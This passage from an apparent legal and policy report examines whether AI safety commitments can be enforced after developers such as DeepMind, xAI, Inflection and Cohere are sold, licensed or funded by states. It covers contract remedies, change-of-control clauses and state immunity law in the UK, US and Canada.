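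A court can order an acquirer to keep a job open, but it cannot make an employee stay. English legislation forbids courts from compelling employees to work, and US courts do not order it either. Key staff left Unknown Worlds while Gill was out, and his reinstatement did not bring them back. If 40 of a developer's 50 safety researchers resign after a dispute with the new owner, the remaining ten may be unable to test the next model properly, even if they have all the processors they are owed.

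The acquirer can also move the work to another subsidiary, where the target's release committee has no authority, and this would weaken the computing promise too. If the acquirer moves projects elsewhere and the target's research computing falls from 50,000 processors to 5,000, the promised 10% is only 500. The ban on "any other corporate lever" suggests that a judge may treat an obvious transfer as evasion, but Will's ban covered existing rights over one studio, and she did not order Krafton to give the studio its next game. Johnson & Johnson's combination of two robot projects shows how an ordinary business reorganisation can leave little of the original project for a court to restore.

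Litigation also takes time. Even with an expedited trial, Gill waited 258 days for his order. A developer that released a new model every three months would have released two in that time. The sellers of Auris were still in court almost seven years after their sale, longer than the term of the example promises. The Ben & Jerry's directors first sued in July 2022, and no court has yet decided whether Unilever broke its promises about the social mission.

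## What happened to commitments when AI developers were sold?

No court has yet ruled on a safety promise made in the sale of an AI developer. The evidence consists of company announcements, later news reports, and the new owners' actions.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose three founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation, puts the price at $600 million and the return to early investors such as Peter Thiel at 5,000%. After the sale, those investors had no financial reason to care how Google ran the laboratory.

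According to the first press reports, Google had agreed to the unusual condition of creating an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes Mustafa Suleyman as the founder who pressed Google hardest for the board. Like the founders of Unknown Worlds, DeepMind's founders did not sell to the highest bidder, as Facebook had offered more money.

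Outsiders learned the form of the promise only five years later, when *DeepMind and Google* revealed that the companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. It put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the control of the ethics board, whose members reportedly included all three founders. In principle, a contract like this is much stronger than a published policy, but one party to it now owned the other. If Google had ignored the ethics board, DeepMind would have had to sue its only shareholder, which could have replaced DeepMind's directors first. The companies could also have disagreed about when the agreement applied, because there is no accepted test for artificial general intelligence.

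According to later accounts, outside advisers held one meeting in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, and the meetings did not continue. An agreement creating a safety committee should therefore specify what happens when a member joins a rival.

DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to negotiate more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the talks ended. The managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. Neither idea made financial sense for Alphabet, which had paid for the laboratory and was still covering its losses. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in the same year Alphabet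 wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. The founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 their only leverage was the threat of leaving.

The Verge reported that a different body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would now oversee DeepMind's work, and that senior Google executives held most of its seats. A DeepMind spokesperson said the laboratory still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". That autonomy has since shrunk. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis, the founder who had run DeepMind from the start, gave up day-to-day control and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff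 burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu works in California and does not have the title of DeepMind chief executive.

Time magazine reported in 2024 that the founders had also obtained a promise from Google not to use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its published AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. If the 2014 promise was in a contract, Hassabis was the person best placed to complain about a breach, and he had by then agreed to the new policy.

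DeepMind's health business shows how much the legal form of a promise can matter. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals and said it would never connect patients' data to Google accounts. Two years later Google moved the health team into Google and disbanded the panel, whose members had no right to refuse the change. The hospitals had contracts with DeepMind that Google could take over only with their agreement, and one hospital trust, in Yeovil, declined.

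### The bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk and including his AI company, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to become the "open-source, safety-focused force for good" it had once been. He made this promise in a press statement, and OpenAI could not have enforced it. He also didn't say whether openness or safety would come first if they conflicted. They could conflict over a dangerous model, because a company cannot take back weights it has published.

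Two days later Musk's lawyers told a federal court that the group would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board dropped its plan to make OpenAI a for-profit company. A bidder that had announced a firm offer under the UK Takeover Code could not have kept the right to withdraw on such a condition. On 14 February the board unanimously rejected the offer, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

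The directors could refuse Musk's bid without showing that they had a better price, because a non-profit has no shareholders and the *Revlon* duty to get shareholders the best price did not apply. They still had a duty not to sell the charity's assets too cheaply. The bid made that duty more pressing, because it put a public price on control just as OpenAI was working out what its non-profit should receive in the restructuring. The non-profit received a 26% stake worth $130 billion that October, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of that was due to the bid.

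OpenAI called the offer a sham meant to disrupt its business and sued Musk over it, and in August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss that claim. Whatever Musk's motives were, the rejected offer is good evidence that a board without shareholders can turn down a very large sum. It provides little evidence about whether promises survive a sale, because no sale took place.

### SpaceX and xAI

A year later Musk combined two of his companies. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI with shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company.

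At that point xAI's two main public commitments on safety were the Seoul commitments, which it had signed in 2024, and a risk management framework it had published in August 2025. One of the framework's targets was for xAI's models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The company had already given up its public benefit status.

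Musk's announcement of the merger was mostly about building data centres in orbit and contained no promise to keep the framework or to give anyone the power to enforce it. This is not surprising, since Musk controlled both companies. In the example sale, the developer's board can demand safety terms because it can refuse to sell, but this deal had no independent owner on the other side to make such a demand. Shareholders of either company could have complained that the exchange ratio was unfair, but that complaint would have been about money rather than safety.

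In the merger, xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, so xAI kept its contracts and debts. It also kept its duties under California's Senate Bill 53, which had taken effect a month earlier, though SpaceX can have xAI's safety framework rewritten.

Former employees told reporters that same month that xAI had neglected safety. Their complaints were mainly about how Musk had run the company before the merger, so they are not evidence that the change of owner weakened anything. Nobody bargained for safety terms in this sale, so it is a poor test of such terms.

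### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that makes small language models for businesses and government agencies. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source cited in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI* (Riehl, 2026) said that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The split of shares supports that reading, since Cohere's shareholders will receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10% (The Next Web, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*).

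In its 16 September press release, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty here means that a government or company keeps control of its data and AI systems and does not depend on a foreign supplier. When the companies first announced their plan in April, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* that organisations were demanding "uncompromising control over their AI stack".

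According to the company's announcement, Cohere plans to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, keep research centres and leadership roles in both countries, and turn Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office into a research centre. One of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives will become chief operating officer of the combined company. Under the UK Takeover Code, a plan for two headquarters would count only as an intention statement, unlike SoftBank's undertaking to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge.

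A safeguard that appears only in a press release gives nobody a right to sue. Who could enforce Cohere's safeguards depends on the legal document that contains them:

- If they are in the company's charter, shareholders can defend them. Changing a Canadian company's charter normally takes two thirds of the votes, so Aleph Alpha's former owners could not block a change with their 10% alone. They would need allies with more than another 23%.
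- If they are in a financing agreement, the investor can enforce them. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that already owned part of Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million to the combined company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, and could have asked for such rights in return. Canada's government joined the investors in October, as Sacra notes.
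- If they are in a contract with a customer, the customer can sue or stop buying. The German government plans to be an anchor customer, meaning a large early buyer on whose orders the company can rely, as reported in The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha shortly after the German startup ousted its*.

A German and a Canadian minister attended the April announcement. Their presence makes it politically awkward for Cohere to abandon its plans but gives neither government a contractual right.

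Sovereignty safeguards also protect something different from safety. A rule that German data must stay in Germany does not affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In this deal, the buyer, Cohere, has a published safety framework. It is one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison and signed the Seoul commitments, while Aleph Alpha is not in the comparison and did not sign. If Cohere applies its framework to the models it acquires, the sale could extend a safety commitment to a developer that had not made one.

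The deal still needed regulators' approval when it was signed. Woollacott (2026) reported on 21 September that the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year (*No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI and*). No one can test whether Cohere keeps its promises until the deal is complete.

### AMD and World Labs

AMD, a US chipmaker, announced on 28 September 2026 that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes models that generate and simulate three-dimensional environments. AMD expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026 if regulators approve it (Dina, 2026, *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock*).

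None of the terms that Dina describes deals with safety or governance. Li will become AMD's chief scientist and report to its chief executive, Lisa Su. The World Labs team will continue its research on models, and Li and her two co-founders will keep leading it. World Labs was not in METR's comparison and did not sign the Seoul commitments, so it may have had no framework for AMD to keep or drop.

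The promise that the team will carry on its research resembles Krafton's promise to leave the studio's managers in charge, but Krafton's was a detailed term in a contract. An announcement that a team "will keep working" sets no time period or number of processors. If AMD later moves the researchers to chip design, they could sue only if their employment contracts or the merger agreement gave them a right to do the research.

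### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

A buyer can also get most of what it wants without buying the company, by hiring the developer's leading researchers and licensing its models. The developer continues to exist with the same shareholders. *M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025) calls such deals "acquihires" and explains that large technology companies turned to them as competition authorities grew wary of ordinary acquisitions.

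Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is the best-known case. Suleyman, who had pushed for DeepMind's ethics board, co-founded Inflection in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and it raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to train large models. Microsoft hired Suleyman, another founder and most of Inflection's 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

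A change-of-control clause gives someone rights when a company gets a new owner. For example, a lender may be able to demand its money back, or a foundation may gain a veto. The clause usually takes effect when someone acquires more than half of the votes, or when the company merges or sells substantially all its assets. A deal like Microsoft's can avoid all of these events.

Suppose the acquirer in the example sale instead pays the developer $5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its models and hires 280 of its 300 researchers, without buying any shares. The developer then distributes the money to its shareholders, who receive $50 for each of their 100 million shares, as they would in a sale. The clause has no effect, because the shareholders still own the company, no merger has taken place, and the developer still owns its models. The safety committee keeps its veto over releases, but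 a company with 20 researchers will probably have no new frontier model to release. Meanwhile, the acquirer can build on the licensed models under its own policies.

Inflection's public commitments followed this pattern. In July 2023, it and six other companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release. The deal did not cancel that promise, and Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after losing most of its staff. METR's 2025 comparison included Microsoft's framework but none from Inflection. The public probably lost little, because Microsoft had made the same promises to the White House and the researchers moved to a company with its own framework, but a less careful buyer could have used the same deal structure.

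Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the two founders, both former Google researchers, along with about 30 of the startup's 130 staff. Character.AI's investors received cash for their shares, much as they would have in a takeover. Character.AI kept its name and millions of users but soon gave up training its own large models.

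That October a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her son, who had used one of the chatbots heavily, killed himself. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims against Google to continue, partly because the plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed to the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case suggests that a licensee may have to answer for harm it allegedly helped to cause, but not that it takes on the developer's promises.

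Competition authorities have been quicker to judge these deals by their substance rather than their form. The UK's CMA decided in 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business by taking over Inflection's team and know-how. The CMA then cleared the deal. Barlow and colleagues report that the German authority also closed its inquiry, and they attribute both decisions to Inflection's limited market presence. The US Federal Trade Commission was still investigating in June 2025. A private contract can copy the CMA's approach by defining a change of control more broadly. The example developer could agree with its foundation that the clause applies if one company hires more than a quarter of the researchers within 12 months, or obtains a licence to any model above the risk threshold.

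A broader definition cannot stop the researchers from leaving. California, where many developers have their offices, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The licence is easier to control, because the acquirer cannot lawfully use the models without one. The developer could write the three promises from the example sale into the licence as conditions, so that it could end the licence if the acquirer broke them. Microsoft's reported $30 million payment suggests that a developer also has some bargaining power over the hiring.

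However, the founders who negotiate the licence may be about to work for the licensee, which will not welcome strict terms. The foundation should therefore have to approve any such licence. It should also be able to enforce the conditions itself, since a developer that has lost most of its staff may lack the will or technical knowledge to do so.

Barlow and colleagues add that a minority investment can work as a "backdoor acquisition" if it brings a board seat or exclusive access to the technology. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. A clause that applied only above 50% would not have covered that deal either.

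### How much the record can show

Google's purchase of DeepMind is the only completed sale of a frontier developer in which the sellers are publicly known to have negotiated a safety promise. The ethics board never became an effective check on Google. Google may have broken the agreement, or the agreement may never have applied because DeepMind had not built what it covered. The founders may also have chosen not to sue because they wanted Google's computing power. One case cannot show which of these explanations is typical, and DeepMind made its deal before any developer had published a safety framework.

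Press coverage also skews the record toward disputed promises, because those are the ones reporters hear about. An acquirer that kept a safety team fully staffed for five years, as promised, might never appear in the news.

Most of the contracts are private. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement remained secret for five years, so Cohere, AMD and SpaceX may also have accepted terms that no outsider has seen. Listed US companies have to file contracts that are material to their business, but they can black out some details, and an agreement to buy a small laboratory may not be material to a very large buyer. Private companies usually don't have to file such contracts.

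A secret term can still bind the acquirer if one of the parties is willing to enforce it. But employees cannot report a breach of a promise they do not know about, and journalists and regulators cannot ask why the acquirer has not kept it. SoftBank and Melrose had to publish their undertakings and report on them every year. As a result, outsiders know much more about the 3,498 jobs at ARM than about DeepMind's ethics board.

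## Can a promise be enforced against a state-linked investor?

Governments and the funds they own have put billions of dollars into AI developers. If one of these investors bought the developer in the example sale and made the same three promises, a foundation that sued over a breach would face state immunity. These rules limit when one country's courts may judge or act against another state. Immunity can stop a case from starting, or it can limit the judge to awarding money. The outcome depends largely on which legal entity signed the promise.

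### Governments, funds and the companies beneath them

A government can buy shares in its own name, usually through a ministry. A claim about those shares is a claim against the state itself, which has the strongest protection.

Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, take different legal forms. Norway's fund is an account at the central bank, which buys the shares. Singapore's two large investors, Temasek and GIC, are both companies, but Temasek owns what it buys, while GIC manages reserves that belong to the government. If GIC promised not to interfere with a developer's safety committee, the developer would need to know whether GIC had signed for itself or for the government.

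Funds also invest through companies they own. One example is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor founded in 2024 by Mubadala, a sovereign fund, and G42, an AI company. Funds often create a new company, called a special purpose vehicle, for a single purchase. A vehicle usually has little or no immunity, but it may own nothing except the developer's shares, so damages against it may be hard to collect.

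### Holdings in the leading developers

The table lists the main state-linked investors that developers, investors or the press have named.

| Developer | State-linked investors | What is known of their rights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, a Mubadala company | No known right to choose a director; the shares the Mubadala company bought in 2024 carried no votes |
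| OpenAI | MGX | None over the board, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Saudi Arabia's Humain | Their xAI shares became SpaceX shares; Elon Musk controls the company |
| Mistral (France) | Bpifrance, a public investment bank | Not published |
| Cohere | Canada's government and its development bank | Not published |
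| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Mubadala | The chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates |

Most of these stakes are small. Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign fund, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it. If that stake was still worth $3 billion at the merger, it became about 0.24% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. GIC jointly led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, but under its share structure no state fund could force a sale of Anthropic or stop one the founders wanted.

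Large investors in a private company also commonly receive its accounts and budgets, and sometimes send an observer to board meetings. These rights normally end when the company lists its shares. Developers rarely disclose which investors have these rights, so a lack of public information is only weak evidence that an investor has none.

A minority investor does not decide when to release a model, so the three promises in the example sale would make little sense for one. A developer might instead ask the investor not to seek a board seat, not to request model weights or unpublished research, and not to vote for weakening the safety committee. A court would readily enforce such promises against a private investor by injunction, since they only forbid things.

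### Suing in England

Suppose a foreign finance ministry buys 10 million of the English developer's 100 million shares, promises never to vote against the safety committee, and then votes against it. The *State Immunity Act 1978* makes a foreign state immune from the UK courts unless an exception applies. One exception is when the state submits to the court's authority, either by prior written agreement or after the dispute has begun. A clause choosing English law does not count as submission.

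If the ministry has not submitted to the court's jurisdiction, the developer can rely on the exception for commercial transactions. It covers providing finance and any other commercial or financial activity that a state does not carry out "in the exercise of sovereign authority". Buying shares on ordinary terms should qualify. The exception does not apply if the parties have agreed otherwise in writing, so the developer should refuse any clause that preserves the ministry's immunities.

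Another exception covers disputes between a UK company and a state that is a member of it, or between that state and the other members. A fellow shareholder could use this exception, but a foundation without shares could not. It does not apply if states own the whole company.

The developer can probably get the ministry into court, but under section 13 of the Act, a judge may not grant an injunction or specific performance against the state without its written consent. Submitting to the court's jurisdiction does not count as consent. The judge could declare that the ministry had broken its promise and award damages, but could not order it to vote differently.

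Serving a claim on a state is also slow. The claimant has to send its papers through the Foreign Office to the state's foreign ministry, and the state's time to respond starts only two months after they arrive. A model due for release in two weeks would be public long before then. The state can agree in advance to accept papers in another way, such as through an agent in London.

Section 14 gives much less protection to a "separate entity", a body that is distinct from the government's executive organs and can sue and be sued. Such an entity is immune only for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority, and only where the state itself would have been immune. A fund with its own legal personality that invests like any private buyer would normally have no immunity, and a court could order it to perform under the ordinary test. But if the fund acted with sovereign authority and then submits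 to the court, it gains the protection of section 13. The sellers should therefore get written consent from the fund as well.

The Act also treats a member of a federation as a separate entity unless the UK government has ordered otherwise. Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates, so its government may have less protection in London than the federal government.

Central banks have more protection than other separate entities. Section 13 protects them even when they are legally distinct from the state, and their property never counts as commercial. In 2005 the High Court refused to let creditors of Kazakhstan take cash and securities that its National Fund held in London through the central bank. Enforcing a promise from a fund structured like Norway's would raise the same difficulty, however commercial the investment.

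### Suing in the United States

The US statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, gives some state-owned companies more protection than English law does at the outset, but gives judges more power once an exception applies. It counts an "agency or instrumentality" as part of the foreign state. This category includes a separate company that is majority-owned by the state or is an "organ" of the state. US companies and companies created under the laws of a third country do not qualify.

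In *Dole Food v Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company qualifies as a state's instrumentality through ownership only if the state itself, rather than another company it owns, holds a majority of the shares when the lawsuit begins. Farm workers from Latin America had sued Dole and other companies over a pesticide. Dole brought in two Israeli chemical companies, which argued unsuccessfully that they were instrumentalities of Israel because the state had owned them through other companies.

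Suppose a state owns all of a fund, the fund owns all of an investment company, and the investment company buys the developer. Only the fund is an instrumentality by ownership. The investment company would have to show that it was an organ of the state, for example because the state created it for a public purpose and closely supervises it. If the buyer is a new company registered in Delaware or the Cayman Islands, it cannot make that argument either.

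When a defendant does have immunity, a claimant usually relies on the exception for commercial activity. The activity must have a sufficient link to the United States, such as a direct effect there. In *Argentina v Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state acts commercially when it does what a private party in a market could do, whatever its reasons. Buying an AI developer for national security reasons would still be commercial under this test. A state can also waive its immunity.

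The US statute has no equivalent of section 13's ban on specific performance. Once an exception to immunity applies, a state is generally liable in the same way as a private person. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds, some creditors refused reduced payments and relied on the country's promise to treat them equally with other bondholders. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld orders that in effect barred Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it also paid these creditors. Argentina still refused, and defaulted again in 2014 because banks in New York could not lawfully pass on its payments to the other bondholders. It settled in 2016 under a new government.

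The creditors succeeded largely because Argentina needed those banks. A foundation trying to stop a release would have similar leverage if the developer's staff and computers were in California, but much less if the state had already moved the model weights to its own territory.

Collecting on a judgment against a foreign state is harder than winning one. A creditor can generally take a state's property in the United States only if the state uses it for commercial activity there and a further condition applies, such as a waiver. Freezing a state's assets before judgment requires an explicit waiver. A state instrumentality that does business in the United States has less protection, because its creditors can often reach any of its property in the country.

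A foreign state can also move a case from a state court to a federal one. A foundation that chose Delaware because of the Krafton ruling might then have its case heard by a federal judge who handles few disputes over company sales. The deal agreement can include a promise not to move the case.

### Suing a government in its own courts

A government that invests at home cannot rely on foreign state immunity, but domestic law can limit the remedies available against it. Section 21 of the UK's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents courts from granting an injunction or specific performance against the government in ordinary civil claims, including contract claims, though they can instead declare the parties' rights. Canada's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act contains a similar rule. In the United States, larger contract claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims,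 which generally awards money.

A declaration often works, because most governments obey their own courts. But a legislature can change the law that the declaration relied on. Unlike section 13, the British and Canadian rules do not let the government consent to an order, so even a well-drafted waiver would not make one available. State-owned companies that are not agents of the government can face ordinary orders, which is a reason to ask such a company to sign as well.

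### What a waiver must cover

The English courts recently had to decide how explicit a state's consent to enforcement must be. *General Dynamics United Kingdom Limited v The State of Libya* (Court of Appeal, 2025) began with an £84 million contract for a military communications system. Arbitrators awarded the company about £16.1 million, and it tried to collect by taking a charge over a house Libya owned in north London. The contract did not mention immunity and provided only that the arbitrators' decision would be "final, binding and wholly enforceable".

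Libya argued that a state gives up this kind of protection only in clear, express words. The court refused to add that condition to section 13, which requires only written consent. According to Slaughter and May, most of the judges thought the phrase in Libya's contract was enough by itself. Swiss law governed the contract, so the court used Swiss rules to interpret the words, but it used English law to decide whether they amounted to consent.

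The case concerned seizing property, but the same subsection governs consent to specific performance. A foundation could argue that a "wholly enforceable" safety promise allows a court to order performance. It would be unwise to depend on that argument, as the phrase in Libya's contract described an arbitration award and the opponent would be a state with good lawyers. A waiver for the example sale should:

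- name the state, the fund and any vehicle, and have each of them sign;
- submit each of them to a named court, and to US federal or state courts if the sellers may need them;
- consent to "any relief", expressly including injunctions and specific performance, before and after judgment;
- consent to enforcement against property, including freezing assets before judgment;
- appoint an agent in the country to receive court papers;
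- accept that the purchase and every promise connected with it are commercial acts.

The sellers must also check who can sign for the state. Under the UK Act, anyone with authority to make a contract for a state also has authority to submit the state to the courts' jurisdiction. The Act has no similar rule for consent to specific performance, but it treats the state's ambassador in London as having authority to give that consent. Sellers of an English developer could ask for the ambassador's signature, or for formal proof that the minister who signs has authority to consent.

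If the developer makes the promises too, enforcement depends less on the waiver of immunity. Under the US statute, a Delaware company is not part of a foreign state, even if a foreign government owns every share. An English company owned by a foreign state would be immune only for sovereign acts. A court could therefore order the developer not to release a model without the committee's consent, and hold it in contempt if it disobeyed. The foundation would need its own right to sue, because the state would choose the developer's directors.

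### Why a fund's promise may not bind the state

A contract binds the bodies that sign it. If only the fund signs, the government behind it is not bound, and another ministry or state company can do what the fund promised not to do. For example, a fund might promise never to ask for a model's weights, but the country's intelligence service could still demand them from a data centre on its territory.

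Courts are reluctant to treat a state and its companies as one. In 2012 the Privy Council, the final court for some British territories and Commonwealth countries, refused to let a creditor of the Democratic Republic of Congo collect the country's debts from its state mining company (the ruling is listed on HSF Kramer's *state immunity* page). The court presumed that a state-owned company with its own assets and management is separate from the state, even if the government has great influence over it. The US Supreme Court had adopted a similar presumption in 1983, with exceptions for extensive control and for fraud or injustice. The same reasoning would make it hard to hold a state to a promise made by its investment fund.

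A state can also give its fund a legal excuse for breaking a promise. In the 1970s a Polish state trading company, Rolimpex, agreed to sell sugar abroad. After a poor harvest, the government banned sugar exports. Rolimpex's contracts excused it if government intervention prevented delivery, and in 1978 the House of Lords let the company rely on that term because it was separate from the government and had not arranged the ban. A sovereign fund could make the same argument if its government passed a law requiring the developer to hand over a model. The agreement should therefore state that acts of the investor's own government do not excuse the investor.

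The most direct solution is for the state to guarantee the promise and waive its own immunity. Few governments would do this for a minority investment, but a government that wanted to buy a whole frontier developer might have to.

### What Cohere promised Canada

In Canada's investment in Cohere, the state received promises instead of making them. On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister, said that the government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in the Toronto developer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere will do in return:

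- create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- put money into research partnerships in Canada and offer openings to students and new graduates;
- continue its cooperation with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on developing and using advanced AI safely.

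The government's stake in Cohere will be small. McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, reports that the money is part of a funding round with a target of C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, and 3.7% if it does not. Like Aleph Alpha's former owners, the government could not block a charter change alone. It would need allies with roughly another 29% of the votes.

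Canada already had links with Cohere. BDC, the state-owned development bank, invested in the company in 2025, according to its *Cohere* page. That year the Government of Canada (2025) also finalised up to C$240 million for a C$725 million computing project. This earlier agreement let Cohere choose the data centre operator, and it picked CoreWeave, an American company, as The Logic reported. Canadian operators objected. Like that agreement, the new promises bind Cohere only to what they cover.

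Like SoftBank's undertakings on ARM, the promises on jobs and computing have numbers and a date, but their published wording would not stop Cohere from cutting staff in 2031. The wording also refers to creating jobs, which Cohere could do while eliminating others. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, reports a larger plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, but the government's published commitments include only the C$1.7 billion.

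Carney said that Cohere will stay Canadian, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). The published promise is narrower, since an American company could buy every share in Cohere and still keep it incorporated in Canada with a head office in Toronto. Cohere's planned second headquarters in Berlin would not break the promise either.

The safety promise is the vaguest of the five. Cohere could satisfy it by attending meetings, without giving the institute access to a model, waiting for test results or following any recommendation. A stronger version would require Cohere to give the institute each new frontier model at least 30 days before release, and forbid the release until the institute had delivered its report or the 30 days had passed. This version would be much easier to enforce because a court could check both dates.

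### Who can veto a sale of Cohere?

The government's list doesn't include a board seat, a veto over a sale or a right to make Cohere buy back the shares. The contract may contain such terms, but Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated it, declined to disclose them to McIntyre. Leslyn Lewis, an opposition critic, has asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or it failed to meet its commitments. Scott (2026) reports in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* that venture capitalists had similar questions about milestones and control.

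Canada has considered exit terms before. Hemmadi's *New federal innovation organization will levy penalties on publicly subsidized IP* described a plan for a federal agency to impose "significant clawbacks" on companies that took its money and then sold to foreign buyers. A clawback like this would not stop a sale. If Cohere had to repay C$1.6 billion on a C$50 billion sale, the buyer could treat the repayment as a 3.2% increase in the price. A veto would be much stronger, because the government could refuse consent until the buyer accepted the safety promise too.

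Immunity would not prevent Canada from suing Cohere, which is a private company. The government would still have to persuade a judge to order performance, and would have a better chance with the headquarters promise than with the one about the safety institute. If Cohere sued the Canadian government for an unpaid instalment, the rule protecting the government would prevent a judge from ordering specific performance, but the judge could declare that the payment was due or award damages.

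### Payment in stages

The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress. An investor that still holds part of the money can respond to a breach by not paying, and leave the company to sue. Withholding payment can also help enforce promises that are too vague for a court order, if the contract lets the government decide whether Cohere has done enough. Canadian law requires a party to use such discretion honestly and for its intended purpose, so the government could not invent a breach because it had changed its mind about AI.

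How strongly a withheld payment affects Cohere depends on the price of the shares. Suppose that Canada pays four instalments of C$400 million, each at the October valuation of C$35.7 billion, and that Cohere breaks a promise after the second:

- If Cohere's value has doubled, the shares for the third instalment are worth C$800 million. Cohere can sell them to someone else at that price and is C$400 million better off without Canada's money.
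- If its value has halved, those shares are worth C$200 million, so Cohere loses C$200 million, and it may struggle to find another investor at all.

The threat is therefore weakest when Cohere is doing well, which is also when a foreign buyer is most likely to appear. If each instalment instead buys shares at the current price, Cohere loses nothing if it can replace Canada with another investor.

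The jobs and computing targets are due in 2030. If Canada has paid everything by 2028, it will have no instalment left to withhold when it learns whether Cohere met them. The promises about headquarters and the safety institute have no published end date and would outlast any payment schedule.

A right to sell the shares back at the original price plus interest would keep up the pressure after the last instalment, but a Canadian company may not buy back its shares if that would leave it unable to pay its debts. Like withholding payments, the right would have little force once the shares had risen in value, because Canada would lose money by using it. A fixed payment for each breach would avoid that problem, as long as it was not so large that a court treated it as a penalty.

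### Is a state a good guardian of safety terms?

A state has some advantages over a foundation or a group of former shareholders. It doesn't need to sell its shares within ten years to repay investors, and it can afford a long lawsuit. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record shows that the agreement for the earlier C$240 million runs until April 2049, far longer than the five-year promises in the example sale. A state also suffers much of the harm if a model helps someone attack its hospitals or power grid, whereas a private investor can lose no more than its stake. And it can employ people who know how to test a model, as Canada's safety institute does.

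The other view is that governments invest in AI mainly for economic and military reasons. Canada's published terms partly support this view. Four of Cohere's five promises concern jobs, infrastructure, location and research, and the fifth, on safety, is the least specific. Riehl (2026) reports in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* that François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, defended the investment by saying that "scale matters" in strategic industries. A minister who wants Cohere to catch up with American developers may not welcome a safety test that delays its next model by three months.

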